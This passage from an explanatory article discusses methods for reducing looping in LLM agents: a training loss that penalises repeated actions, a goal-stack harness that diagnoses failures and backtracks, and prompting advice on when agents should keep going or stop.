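*L* = −log *S*(β[log(π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))])

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an action, π₀ is the probability before training, and *S* is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β was 0.05. At the start, π equals π₀, so the expression in square brackets is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. The loss falls as the model comes to prefer the later action over the repeat by more than it did before.

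The loss can be low even if the later action doesn't become more likely. In one training log, the model had mainly learned to avoid the repeat, whose average log-probability fell by 92.0, while that of the later action fell by 7.1. The bracket is then 84.9, which multiplied by β gives 4.2 and a loss of about 0.01.

The trained model also learned to finish sooner. At 250 points just before a loop, the untrained model gave a final answer 3.6% of the time and the trained model 24.0%. On Qwen3-8B, training reduced the share of runs with loops from 57.3% to 6.1% and the steps per task from 15.00 to 4.67, while success hardly changed. On the tasks that the trained model answered most quickly, the two models were equally accurate, but the untrained model took nearly five times as many steps, so the extra steps apparently achieved nothing.

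An agent could reduce loops just by doing less. Suppose it can't tell repeats from new actions, and at least 20% of its actions are repeats. To average less than half a loop per run, it can take at most 2.5 actions. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. The trained model did better than the limit because it also learned to tell repeats from new actions. The share of its repeated calls that returned something new rose from 29.9% to 69.8%, and it looped less often at every stage of a run. With a higher learning rate, training went too far. Loops fell to 0.7% of runs, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and success dropped to 19.3%.

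Larger models benefited more. Training cut Qwen3-32B's looping from 38.5% of runs to 12.9% and raised its success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%. It solved 46.7% of tasks with the full history, so training recovered most of the success lost to context compression. Results varied in other settings. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on several kinds of task looped less in simulated science experiments, but its success rate fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

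The method targets exact repeats, so it helps little with near-identical patches. In coding, it might even teach a bad habit, because it would count the Django agent's sensible repeated test runs as mistakes.

### Going back to an earlier goal

*Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) changes the harness so that an agent can revise its plan at the right level. The harness keeps a stack of goals, with the user's task at the bottom and the current goal on top. When a goal becomes active, an action fails or the situation changes, the harness prompts the model to check whether the current goal still serves the task and can be achieved yet. After two failures in a row on the same goal, it prompts the model for a diagnosis.

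| Diagnosis | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Something necessary is missing | Adds it as a new goal |
| The agent has divided the task badly | Returns to the goal below and plans again |
| The failure is temporary | Allows another try |
| The current path can't lead anywhere | Marks it as failed and returns to the goal below |

In one task, an agent had to settle a shared dinner bill through a payment app. An ordinary agent got an error because it hadn't logged in, then switched between forbidden requests, faulty logins and searches of the documentation until it ran out of steps. With the new harness, the model identified the missing login, added it as a goal, and completed the payments. The original plan was sound, so a rule that ended it after a few failures would have been a mistake.

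The method beat an ordinary agent with all three models in every test environment, but the gains varied widely. On the harder tasks of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in simulated apps, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 8.6% to 30.7%, while GPT-4o's rose by only 1.4 points. Qwen used about twice as many tokens with the method as it did as an ordinary agent. Two ordinary attempts at each task would have used a similar number but solved at most 17.3% of the tasks, even if they never solved the same one, so the extra tokens alone don't explain the gain.

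In the science experiments, it is less clear that the remedy beats a simple retry. Success rose from 33.2% to 47.4%, but with 2.4 times as many tokens. Two ordinary attempts could reach 55% if their successes were independent and an outside check picked the right one. They would do worse in practice, because an agent that fails a hard task once tends to fail it again, but they might still be competitive.

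The harness repaired plans more often than it abandoned them. On AppWorld, it added a missing goal in 34% to 94% of runs, depending on the model and task difficulty, and returned to an earlier goal in only 4% to 27%. Both of its checks were necessary. When Liu, Kang and colleagues removed the diagnosis, GPT-4o solved fewer of the harder AppWorld tasks than it did as an ordinary agent.

For the Django agent, the right diagnosis after two failed edits would be that it had divided the task badly. The harness would then drop the goal of fixing the validation method and return to the question of why required fields weren't enforced. But the same model that attributed the problem to the validation method has to make this diagnosis. If it keeps its first explanation, it may label the failure temporary and try again.

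### Telling agents to keep going

Developers also have to stop agents from giving up too soon. OpenAI's 2025 guide to prompting GPT-4.1 recommended telling agents to keep going until they had completely resolved the user's request. Its GPT-5 guide, published later that year, offered similar wording but also included prompts for making agents stop sooner, such as one that set a fixed limit on tool calls.

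An instruction to keep going is reasonable if a success is worth many steps. In the household chores, letting Llama 70B decide when to stop saved 5.2 steps per task but lowered its success rate by 14.9 percentage points. If a success is worth 100 steps, the lost successes are worth 14.9 steps per task, more than the 5.2 saved. Stopping is a better choice when something useful happens next, such as a stronger model taking over or a person receiving an honest report that the agent found no fix.

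The instruction "keep going" is ambiguous because it can apply to the task or to the current plan. A developer could tell the Django agent to keep working until the bug is fixed but still apply the three-edit limit to its current plan. The harness could count the edits so that the limit wouldn't depend on the agent's assessment of its progress.
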